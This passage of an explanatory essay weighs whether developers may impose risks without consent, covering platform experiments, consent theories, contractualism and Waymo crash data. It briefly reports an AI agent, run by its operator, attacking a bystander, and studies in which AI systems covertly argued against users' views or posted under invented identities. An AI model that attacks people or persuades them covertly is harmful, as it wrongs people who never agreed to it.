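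Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In six studies of company policies, participants accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy it tested, even if it involved deception and lacked consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they also disliked the experiment, but less than they disliked that policy.

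*Experimentation Aversion* (2019), by the same three researchers, explains how the earlier result could have arisen even if no one disliked experiments. If 30 per cent of diners can't eat dairy and another 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 per cent, but randomly serving one or the other is unacceptable to 60 per cent. In Meyer's driverless-car scenario, 11.5 per cent of participants objected to one policy, 19 per cent to the other, and 28 per cent to the experiment. If no one objected to both policies, 30.5 per cent would have had a reason to reject the experiment, which is more than the 28 per cent who objected to it.

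Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how one person would have rated both policies. Across seven scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and people's less-preferred policy scored an estimated 3.44, practically the same. Dietvorst and colleagues left out the hospital and drug scenarios, which they thought had other flaws. In the hospital scenario, for example, the director could use both badges and posters, so a reader may wonder why he withholds either from anyone.

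Meyer's group then had each participant rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,955 people about five scenarios. In every scenario except the one about driverless cars, participants on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. Overall, 24 per cent objected to an experiment without objecting to either policy, though 37 per cent ranked the experiment best of the three.

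This answers the dessert problem, but the result may depend on the wording. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven replications with 5,200 people and concludes that there is no general pattern. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that the one replication that closely copied the original study found the aversion. The other six changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which mattered. It seems safe to say that a minority of people dislike some experiments for reasons beyond what the experiments contain, but not that the public dislikes experiments in general.

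In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn says that Facebook's users objected to getting sadder feeds and would have objected even more if Facebook had done it to everyone. He therefore advises companies to avoid harming users and to tell them about tests. If he is right, companies have little reason to keep their tests secret. If Meyer and colleagues are right, a company that is open about its tests may lose some goodwill, but neither that loss nor a survey in which strangers approve of a test shows that the company's users have agreed to anything.

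The comparison with an untested launch also works only if the company might have launched what it tested. That was true of Pearson's messages and probably of Koko's drafts, but not of the false match scores at OkCupid, a dating site that told some pairs they were a 90 per cent match when its formula put them at 20 per cent. The Zurich researchers' false identities are even harder to defend this way, because the researchers would not have posted as assault survivors without the study.

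### When researchers may skip consent

An American review board can waive consent under the Common Rule if a study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and if the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, the researchers must also show that anonymous data would not be enough. Researchers must debrief subjects where appropriate, which means giving them the relevant information afterwards.

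The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists deceive people only if the study is valuable enough and has no workable alternative, and never about something likely to cause severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can and let people withdraw their data. A middle course is to ask people beforehand whether they will join a study whose purpose they will learn only later. They then know that something is being kept from them and can refuse.

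Although these rules did not bind Facebook, its study might have met several of them. Hiding some posts for a week arguably posed minimal risk, and telling people which emotions Facebook was filtering could have spoiled the result. Facebook could instead have recruited volunteers for unspecified experiments, but they might have differed from its other users. Grimmelmann replies that if a risk of skewed results were enough to override consent, researchers would never need to ask for it. Facebook did not debrief participants, though it could easily have done so even without asking for consent first. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, suggested that it could have emailed them the results and links to the posts they had missed. Hancock, who co-wrote the study, later supported debriefing too.

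Koko has a weaker case for a waiver. It could have asked each person whether they would accept a reply that AI had helped to write, and their answers would have been useful. Its users were also looking for emotional support, so a board could not assume that the risk was minimal, even with a human checking each message. Debriefing is a poor substitute for asking first, because it comes too late for people to refuse. If Morris's first account is accurate, learning that a machine had helped write a comforting message was also unpleasant in itself.

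The Zurich team could more plausibly say that asking first would have ruined its study, since people may read an argument differently if they know a machine wrote it. But Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments on thousands of paid participants who knew they would be talking to AI. Supporters of Donald Trump still moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to ten points towards the other side.

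Researchers can even study hidden persuasion among people who have joined an experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Neither kind of study reproduces a public forum where people believe they are arguing with each other, so the Zurich researchers might have learned something extra, but they could have learned it without inventing an assault survivor. They also overrode a forum rule that protected members from undisclosed AI, which makes it hard to claim that the study left the members' rights intact.

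### Proposals for reviewing platform and AI tests

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, wants regulators to treat much more of what technology companies do as human experimentation. She argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that software firms now release unfinished products and watch what happens, and that generative AI is an extreme case. Current regulation largely leaves individuals to protect themselves from an experiment they may not be able to see. Taylor would update the definition of experimentation to include digital testing, so that authorities could hold companies accountable for it. She does not say which tests would need approval or who would give it. If every small change needed a board's permission, companies might well launch changes without testing them, as Meyer and colleagues fear.

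Kane, writing for the research institute Data & Society in June 2026, focuses on the right to leave. A research participant can usually withdraw at any time, but someone who uses an AI product can often do little more than change a few settings or give up the product. Kane recommends that researchers who use AI explain why they use it and how far they can keep people's data from companies. Her advice deals mainly with data, but deleting data would not have undone the week of gloomier posts that Facebook showed some users.

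Stricter rules for universities alone could leave only companies able to run these experiments. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich study as unethical but defend experiments that serve the public. Zurich's committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future studies. Such coordination would give a forum's moderators a chance to object, although they can't consent on behalf of 3.8 million members.

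A workable scheme would probably have to treat tests differently depending on what they do to people. For routine changes, a general notice and a real way to opt out may be enough. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI took a small step towards asking first by promising to try some new versions on volunteers. Tests that deceive people or involve users in distress need prior agreement, or an independent board's decision to waive it. That decision would have to bind companies as well as universities, since Facebook did not need a board's approval and the Zurich researchers were free to ignore their board.

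## Why not ask everyone at risk for consent?

The simplest way to protect people would be a rule that no one may impose a risk on them without their informed consent. Developers would have to explain the danger to everyone they might harm, and could go ahead only if everyone agreed. Some proposals come close to this. *Consenting to Geoengineering* (Wong, 2016) discusses the Oxford Principles, guidelines for research on deliberately altering the climate. Under these guidelines, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their consent.

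Asking everyone at risk for consent is easy in a small group. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift for a ship. He asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver knows whom to ask, the passengers know the danger, and he can wait for the ship to pass if one of them objects, but developers often have none of these advantages.

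### Whom to ask and what to tell them

A rocket company that asked for consent at every house below its flight path would still miss anyone driving through on launch day. Some technologies also affect people who aren't alive yet. Wong points out that if geoengineering changes the climate for generations, a strict consent rule would require their agreement too.

Informed consent requires information about risks that the developer may not have. Martin and Schinzinger, who proposed informed consent as the rule for engineering, wanted developers to publicise the "information that a rational person would need". Van de Poel objects that this information sometimes isn't available for an experimental technology. Uber could have warned pedestrians that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers, but companies can't warn people about faults they haven't found yet.

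A year later, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) took a more hopeful view of consent under uncertainty in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*. They discuss nanomaterials, which are engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre and whose hazards toxicologists were still debating. They note that medicines often have unexpected side effects after they go on sale, and that volunteers in drug trials accept even more uncertainty. People can therefore consent to a poorly understood risk if somebody tells them how little is known. This is convincing where they can change their minds later. A volunteer who hears bad news can leave the trial, but a family living beside a chemical plant would have to sell their house.

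### One refusal stops everyone

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not work outside medicine when a decision affects a whole group. Medical risks usually fall on one patient at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, a patient can veto a treatment even if many expert physicians recommend it. Her refusal doesn't stop the surgeon from operating on the next patient. But a chemical company can't limit its plant's risks to the neighbours who agreed to them, so if every neighbour had a right to refuse, any one of them could block the plant for everyone.

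Suppose a company needs the consent of all 10,000 residents of a town to build a plant there, and each resident independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing. On average, ten people would refuse. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent. For the plant to have a 50 per cent chance of approval, each resident would need to be about 99.993 per cent likely to agree. Real neighbours influence each other, which could make unanimity more likely, but one determined opponent would still prevent it.

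A veto can also leave other people in danger. If the town wanted a flood barrier instead of a chemical plant, one resident who feared the barrier might burst could keep the other 9,999 exposed to floods, a risk they wouldn't have consented to either.

The company could ask everyone and go ahead if most people agreed. Hansson thinks this would not be informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström). Similarly, a patient who refuses an operation has not consented to it, even if the other patients on her ward vote for it.

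Hansson's most important objection is that consent comes too late, when people can only accept or reject a finished proposal. They may want to help decide what is proposed. Residents might welcome a smaller plant, or the same plant ten miles away, but they can't suggest either on a consent form.

Asveld (2006) argues in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that people are more likely to question the purpose of a new technology than the purpose of medicine. Most patients already want to be healthy, so a doctor seldom has to defend that aim. But opponents of masts for third-generation mobile phones said the existing network was good enough and called the new masts "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to medicine, but should give each individual less power to decide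 the outcome.

### Asking representatives or the majority

Martin and Schinzinger recognized that developers often can't identify everyone at risk. They would then let a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk. This keeps the decision with people who could be harmed and who have had time to study the danger. However, van de Poel notes that they don't make clear whether the group must be unanimous.

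If a panel must agree unanimously to consent on the town's behalf, a small one will often miss the people who object. In a town of 10,000 where about ten residents oppose the plant, a randomly chosen panel of 100 would have about a 90 per cent chance of agreeing unanimously (0.999^100). Van de Poel doubts that a majority vote by the panel would still be informed consent, though it may be another way of respecting people's autonomy. A patient can choose a relative to decide for her if she falls unconscious, but most of these residents would have no part in choosing the panel.

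A vote of the whole town would count everybody, but it would still expose the losing side to the risk, and it would give equal weight to people with very different amounts at stake. If 200 residents live beside the site and the other 9,800 live far enough away to get the jobs without the danger, the 200 will probably be outvoted.

The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to Hansson that consent can still be useful in group decisions. He thinks a veto is only sometimes appropriate. For example, it would be strange if a landowner could forbid other people to use land that meant nothing to her, even if they needed it to survive. Where a veto is inappropriate, Varelius would give people decision-making power in proportion to what they have at stake.

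In the town, this could mean giving each of the 200 neighbours 50 votes, so that their 10,000 votes could block the plant against the others' 9,800. With 48 votes each, they would have 9,600 and lose, so whoever set the weights could decide the result. Varelius's proposal is fairer to the neighbours than an ordinary vote, but it doesn't fully answer Hansson, because a neighbour who loses a weighted vote still can't opt out.

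### Consent through residence or use

Another suggestion is that people have already consented by the way they live. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that anyone who travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. By similar reasoning, Elaine Herzberg would have accepted Uber's test when she stepped into a road where the state allowed such tests. David Hume's classic reply, from 1748, is that a man carried aboard a ship asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

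The philosopher A. John Simmons explained when silence counts as consent. If the chairman of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections, the members who say nothing have consented, provided they know he is asking, have enough time and an easy way to object, and would not face terrible consequences for objecting. Herzberg did not know that anyone was asking her anything. People who live near a proposed plant may know, but moving away can mean losing their home and job.

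Starr's method would let experts infer consent to a new technology from the risks people already take, such as driving. Wong, drawing partly on a 1982 article by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, objects that people may apply different values to purchases and public decisions, and that their values change over time. A woman who drives to work gets the benefit of the trip, so her driving is poor evidence that she would accept an equal risk from somebody else's rocket. Wong adds that the method gives power to experts, who can announce that the public has consented without asking anyone.

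Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, rejects a similar claim about AI in *Objection 1* (2024), that because so many of us use it, we must consent to what its developers are doing. She accepts that many people like these products, and notes that ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch. But she argues that consent has to be informed, and that few users know, for instance, how much energy AI consumes. Consent must also be free, and some people use a technology because they fear falling behind at work without it. Samuel says she would not be on the social network X if her job didn't seem to require it.

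These two replies are weaker than she suggests. Few people know the full environmental harm caused by anything they buy, and many use a telephone mainly because their work requires it, but it would be odd to say that none of them consented to what they buy or use. She argues more persuasively that even if using a chatbot counts as consent to that chatbot, it doesn't count as consent to the companies' larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose system that would outperform humans. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy* (2024), also ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all.

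A simpler problem with the claim is that users can't consent for anybody else. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun chose to run it, but Scott Shambaugh, whom it attacked, made no such choice. People's use of a product can show that they want it and perhaps that they accept its risks to themselves, but not that bystanders accept any risk.

### What a reasonable person would accept

When the people at risk can't answer for themselves, a developer could ask what they would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. It makes the developer justify the risk from the point of view of the people who will bear it, and it can include future generations. Steel's comparison with an unconscious patient relies on the same idea.

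The weakness of hypothetical consent is that no one has actually agreed. Wong cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who questioned in the 1970s whether an imaginary agreement can bind a real person. If a resident has read the plans for a chemical plant and refused, the company can't turn her refusal into consent by saying that a reasonable person would have accepted. The company could argue that the plant is safe, useful and fair to her, but then those reasons justify the plant, if anything does, and her imaginary agreement adds nothing.

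Wong also doubts that all reasonable people would agree about geoengineering, because it could change what a good life and a good society look like. A farmer who depends on the monsoon and a family whose island is disappearing under the sea might disagree about cooling the planet, even if both are reasonable and well informed.

### Paying people to accept the risk

Compensation is closer to real consent if people can turn it down. A resident who freely accepts $500 a year to live near a plant has made a bargain and may be better off for it. But if she gets the money and the plant whatever she says, she has been compensated in advance for harm without agreeing to the risk.

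In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate for burying the country's nuclear waste. It offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada did not take the money, and its governor formally objected in 2002, but Congress overrode him.

Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in 1993 that burying nuclear waste in Nevada would violate the requirement of free and informed consent. Most Nevadans opposed the plan, and the people who would live near the waste thousands of years later could neither consent nor negotiate compensation. She has also warned that poor communities and workers may accept a danger only because they badly need the money. Refusing to let them accept it could leave them even poorer, so it is better to ensure they have other ways to earn a living.

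Offering people money can make them less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. Just over half said they would accept it. When the interviewers also offered an annual payment, support fell to about a quarter. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty.

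Paying people doesn't remove the veto either. Suppose the company in the town of 10,000 expects to make $10 million from its plant, and 9,999 residents agree to take $500 each. The company would have about $5 million left, and the last resident could demand nearly all of it, even if the plant hardly bothered her.

### Where people can leave and where they can't

Hansson's objections apply to groups. He accepts that a company may still be able to get informed consent from individual customers and employees, and Spruit and colleagues examine both cases. Someone buying sunscreen can avoid nanoparticles if the label mentions them and the shop sells another kind. A factory worker who handles the same particles every day may know more about them, but she depends on her employer for her wages. Spruit and colleagues point out that careful thought can't make up for having no alternative. An employer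 who wanted real consent would have to offer her other work at the same pay.

Developers can often create a way for people to avoid a trial where none exists. A company testing delivery robots could publish the robots' routes and hours so that people could take another street. This would give pedestrians more choice than Herzberg had, though it wouldn't amount to full consent, because they would have to change their plans for the company's benefit.

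People may be unable to opt out of geoengineering, since nobody can leave the climate. Wong thinks that those who call it undemocratic for this reason are assuming that democracy requires everyone affected to take part in a decision. Someone who prefers representative democracy might be satisfied if legitimate governments decided. Wong doesn't choose between these views, but suggests that the right kind of consent could depend on the technology and on what the people affected believe about democracy. This would be easier to work out for a local trial than for spraying sulphate around the world, which would affect people who live under many governments and disagree about who should decide. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) go further in *Earned Consent* and argue that even a refusal by states and their citizens can be overridden.

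Häggström also rejects an individual veto over technologies that affect everyone, because he thinks it would halt technological progress. He argues that AI companies instead need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he wrote that neither condition had been met.

Häggström uses the word "consent" loosely, since an election would still leave the losing side exposed. But a collective decision can meet some of Hansson's objections if the process starts early enough. The town could learn what is and isn't known about the plant, propose a different site or design, and reject the plant before the company has spent its money. If the town then approved it, the ten residents still opposed would have had a say but would not have consented, and the town would still owe them a reason why they should bear the risk.

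## When is it fair to impose a risk without consent?

The town owes its ten remaining objectors a reason, but philosophers disagree about what would be a good one. Telling them that they are unlikely to be hurt may not be enough if they get nothing from the plant. But people put each other at risk every day without explaining themselves. A driver who overtakes a cyclist slightly raises the cyclist's chance of dying, and hardly anyone thinks she needs his permission.

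### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Most people accept that everyone has a right not to be killed or injured. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating that right would itself be a violation. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, presents this as the problem that rights-based theories must solve. If any chance is a violation, nobody may drive a car or light a stove. The survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) calls this the "problem of paralysis". Its starting point is that people can't all have a right against every risk, because almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk.

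Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" discusses a case in which she turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Critics reply that both can't be true, since turning on the stove was how she caused the death. If Thomson is correct, a developer can't use people's right not to be harmed to determine what it may do beforehand, when nobody knows whether any harm will follow.

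Rejecting a right against risk also raises a problem. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Smith, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, considers such "pure" risks, in which no harm follows. The neighbour or a passer-by could justifiably have used even extreme force to stop the man, and he may deserve severe punishment. Yet he hasn't harmed her, so if he infringed any right of hers, the obvious candidate is a right not to be put at risk.

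The philosopher Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways of keeping this right without forbidding everything. One is to say that only risks above a certain threshold violate anyone's rights. But any particular threshold is hard to justify, and small risks add up. If the threshold were a one in 100,000 chance of death per year, and 1,000 companies each exposed a resident to slightly less than that, none of them would violate her rights, but her chance of being killed that year would be about 1 per cent.

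The other approach is to let people impose risks as long as they pay compensation. If a life is worth $10 million and a driver gives each pedestrian she passes a one-in-ten-billion chance of dying, she owes each of them a tenth of a cent. Collecting the money would cost far more than that. Holm finds serious practical problems with both approaches and concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to the right unless somebody can say where the threshold lies.

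Steigleder (2012) is more hopeful in *Risk and Rights*, arguing that people who impose risks also have rights and proposing two principles that account for both sides. His argument fits driving fairly well, because people could hardly live ordinary lives if they were never allowed to endanger anyone. It helps a technology developer less, since an ordinary life doesn't require testing rockets.

### Three launches with one expected death each

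The theories are easier to compare if the expected number of deaths stays the same and only the people exposed change. Suppose a company can put an internet satellite into orbit by one of three routes. The first crosses a city of a million people, and falling debris gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The second crosses an island where ten people live, each with a one-in-ten chance. On the third, a spent booster is certain to kill a lighthouse keeper, and the company can't reach him in time to move him. The satellite is worth $100 to each of a million customers, all of whom live elsewhere.

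If each person's fate is independent of the others', the numbers are as follows:

| People exposed | Each person's chance of dying | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one person dies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City, 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Island, 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 65% |
| Lighthouse, 1 | certain | 1 | 100% |

A project passes a cost-benefit analysis if everyone's gains add up to more than everyone's losses. To put a price on a death, analysts usually start from what people would pay to avoid a small risk. If each person in the city would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The customers gain $100 million, so every launch has a net gain of $90 million, and the company has no reason to prefer the city to the lighthouse.

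An economist might object that the keeper wouldn't sell his life for $10 million or any other sum. An analysis based on what each person would accept would distinguish between the three launches, but analysts normally apply one average value to every death. They also don't require the company to pay anybody, only that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

*Risk Ethics* objects more broadly to utilitarianism, the moral theory behind adding up gains and losses across people. It argues that under this theory a large enough gain to one person can justify any loss to another, and it makes no difference whether someone takes a risk for her own benefit or exposes somebody else to it. However, utilitarianism does count every death equally, and a company that ignored total deaths could choose a plan that killed more people.

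### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, starts from what people could justify to each other. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any rule permitting it. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time and does not add them up. In his best-known example, an accident has trapped a technician at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

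A risky launch may not hurt anyone, so contractualists have to decide what the people below can complain about. Ex ante contractualism judges each person's complaint by their prospects before the launch. A one-in-ten chance of death gives someone a strong complaint, while a one-in-a-million chance gives them a very weak one.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends this view with a hypothetical case in which a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 0.1 per cent chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed. About 1,000 children would die if doctors used the second vaccine, but a parent thinking only of her own child would probably choose it. Frick holds that doctors could therefore justify that choice to every child.

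On this view, the company may fly over the city, because a resident's complaint about a risk they would pay $10 to avoid is weaker than a customer's complaint about losing $100 if the company cancelled the launch. It may not fly over the island or the lighthouse, because a one-in-ten chance of death is far worse than losing $100, and certain death is worse still.

Ex ante views run into trouble when someone learns more about who will be harmed. Suppose a calculation could show which resident of the city the debris will kill, though too late to warn her. On an ex ante view, the launch is permissible before the calculation, when everybody has a tiny complaint, but wrong afterwards, when one person has an overwhelming complaint, although the same woman dies either way. The company would therefore have a reason not to run the calculation. Suikkanen reports the same general objection in *Ex Ante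 and Ex Post Contractualism*, that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer tries to repair the view by discounting a complaint according to the objective chance of harm instead of how little people know. If the laws of physics already determine who will die, that person's complaint is as strong as the lighthouse keeper's, even if nobody has calculated who it will be. If the outcome is truly random, each resident has only a weak complaint.

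The same distinction could apply to a driverless car. If the car fails at random, all pedestrians share the danger. If its software can't recognise a certain kind of wheelchair, the people who use that wheelchair face most of the danger, even if the developer knows only that the average risk is small.

Ex post contractualists judge a risk by the losses people end up with. The company can foresee that the city launch will probably kill someone, even though it can't say who. That person's death is much worse than any customer's slower internet connection, so she could reject the launch. Ten such launches would raise the chance of at least one death to more than 99.99 per cent, but each resident's risk would still be only about one in 100,000. Ex post contractualists therefore treat the city much like the island, and give the person who dies protection she would not have if they judged the launch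 by her small risk beforehand.

Judging risks by their outcomes seems to forbid too much. A year of flying, building and driving is almost certain to kill somebody, often for benefits that are small for each person. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm accepts that the view appears to prohibit many valuable activities, though he thinks it can be defended against its critics. Scanlon answered that banning everything that might kill someone would also burden everyone heavily, so people can reasonably demand only proper precautions. Korbinian Rüger prefers judging by outcomes because he thinks judging by prospects has consequences that few contractualists could accept, as he argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

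The two views also differ on what the company owes a victim's family. If the city launch was justified because each resident's risk was small, the woman who died had no stronger complaint than her neighbours who lived. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view therefore can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. He thinks compensation is an important part of a compromise between banning such practices and just allowing them. This seems right for most new technologies. A developer could have good reason to fly over the city and still owe compensation to anyone hurt, since the developer, not the victim, chose the launch.

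### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

In a 2003 article, "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance", Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Although he objected that one refusal can block a whole town's project, he does not conclude that developers may ignore the people who refuse.

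Driving is the simplest case. Other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too, or use an ambulance, a bus or a shop that lorries supply. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. A farmer might accept the danger from a nearby chemical plant that makes his fertiliser, while the plant's workers accept some risk from his pesticides. The arrangement is justified because each of them is better off with it. A large gain to the rest of society can't make up for one person's loss.

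None of the city's residents is a customer of the satellite company, so this launch gives them nothing. It might still be fair if they benefited from other satellites and other cities shared the risk by having launches pass over them too. The islanders would need an enormous benefit to make up for a one-in-ten chance of death. The lighthouse keeper is certain to die, so it is hard to see how any such system could work to the keeper's advantage.

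A developer that wants to expose bystanders to risk from a product that doesn't benefit them needs a way to make this fair. It could offer them a share of the benefit, such as a cheap service or a payment, or try to show that they gain from a wider practice of testing, in which other people bear risks for products the bystanders use. But that practice must also share its risks and benefits fairly. If companies always tested in poor districts and sold mainly in rich ones, people in the poor districts would have a complaint even if each test were very safe and brought them some small benefit.

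Hansson's criterion doesn't specify how widely to define the system, and a lot depends on that choice. A company could excuse almost any trial by saying that everyone benefits from technological progress, while considering a single launch alone, as a resident might, would rule out almost all of them. Developers have an obvious interest in a wide definition. But the criterion does require them to explain what the resident gets, whereas in a cost-benefit analysis other people's gains can offset her losses.

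### The cost of waiting

Caution also harms people who never consented to it. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads in 2015, and asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how two of the research organisation's staff, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to answer his question.

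In RAND's 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves modelled 500 scenarios that differed in when automated cars arrive, how widely people adopt them and how they improve. For each scenario, they estimated deaths if the cars were allowed on sale once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10 per cent policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in every condition explored over 30 years. The number of additional lives saved ranged from almost none to more than half a million.

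An early release saves hundreds of thousands of lives only if the cars get much better afterwards, and improve sooner because people are using them. By a rough calculation, cars that were 10 per cent safer and did a tenth of all American driving would save about 35,200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 352 lives a year. If they did all the driving, they would save 3,520 a year, or about 106,000 over 30 years. At 90 per cent safer, they would save nearly 32,000 a year.

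That assumption is plausible, because cars on the road meet situations that engineers didn't think to simulate. But developers can also learn from test tracks, simulations and cars with trained supervisors. An early release could even slow progress if a shocking crash turned the public against the technology. The 500 scenarios show what would follow from different assumptions, but not how likely each one is.

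The model also starts with cars that are already safer than people, so it doesn't justify testing a car that may still be more dangerous, as Uber's was when it hit Elaine Herzberg. Cost-benefit analysis could justify that test too. Suppose cars that were 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers did 1 per cent of American driving for two years. They would cause about 70 extra deaths. If this brought the 90 per cent improvement forward by one year, it would save nearly 32,000 lives. But a developer could estimate the extra deaths better than the lives saved, which depend on its own forecast of how fast its cars will improve.

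The people who bear the early risk may not be the ones who benefit. A young cyclist could gain from decades of safer roads, so her lifetime prospects might improve even if her risk rose for two years. An 85-year-old pedestrian might live only through the two riskier years. Under the ex ante view, he would have a complaint that the cyclist doesn't have, and under Hansson's criterion, the developer would owe him some other benefit.

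### What Waymo's crash records show

When Kalra and Groves wrote, nobody could check whether driverless cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and there are enough crash records to compare. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human crashes. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (uncertainty range 87 to 99 per cent). They also had fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, by more than chance could easily explain.

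Waymo has since used the same methods for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its latest figures for people outside cars are these:

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These are impressive results for bystanders, who have no seat belts or airbags and didn't order the taxi. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. But the company chose the methods, and the figures for human drivers depend on estimates. For example, it assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82.

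A more independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that people would probably have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, mile for mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the cars crashed slightly more often than people. IIHS didn't give separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists.

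Neither comparison settles whether the cars kill fewer people. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so the expected number of deaths over the distance Waymo has covered is only about three. If the true average were three, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no deaths. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to test this, and combines deaths with serious injuries, which its cars reduced by 95 per cent. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. A city could decide that a new technology should at least match a sober, attentive driver.

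A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it can be to compare a driverless car with a human driver. On 23 January 2026 a child ran out from behind a tall parked car near a primary school and was hit by a Waymo, suffering minor injuries. The company said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that its model showed an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The model may be right about braking, but a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, because there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby.

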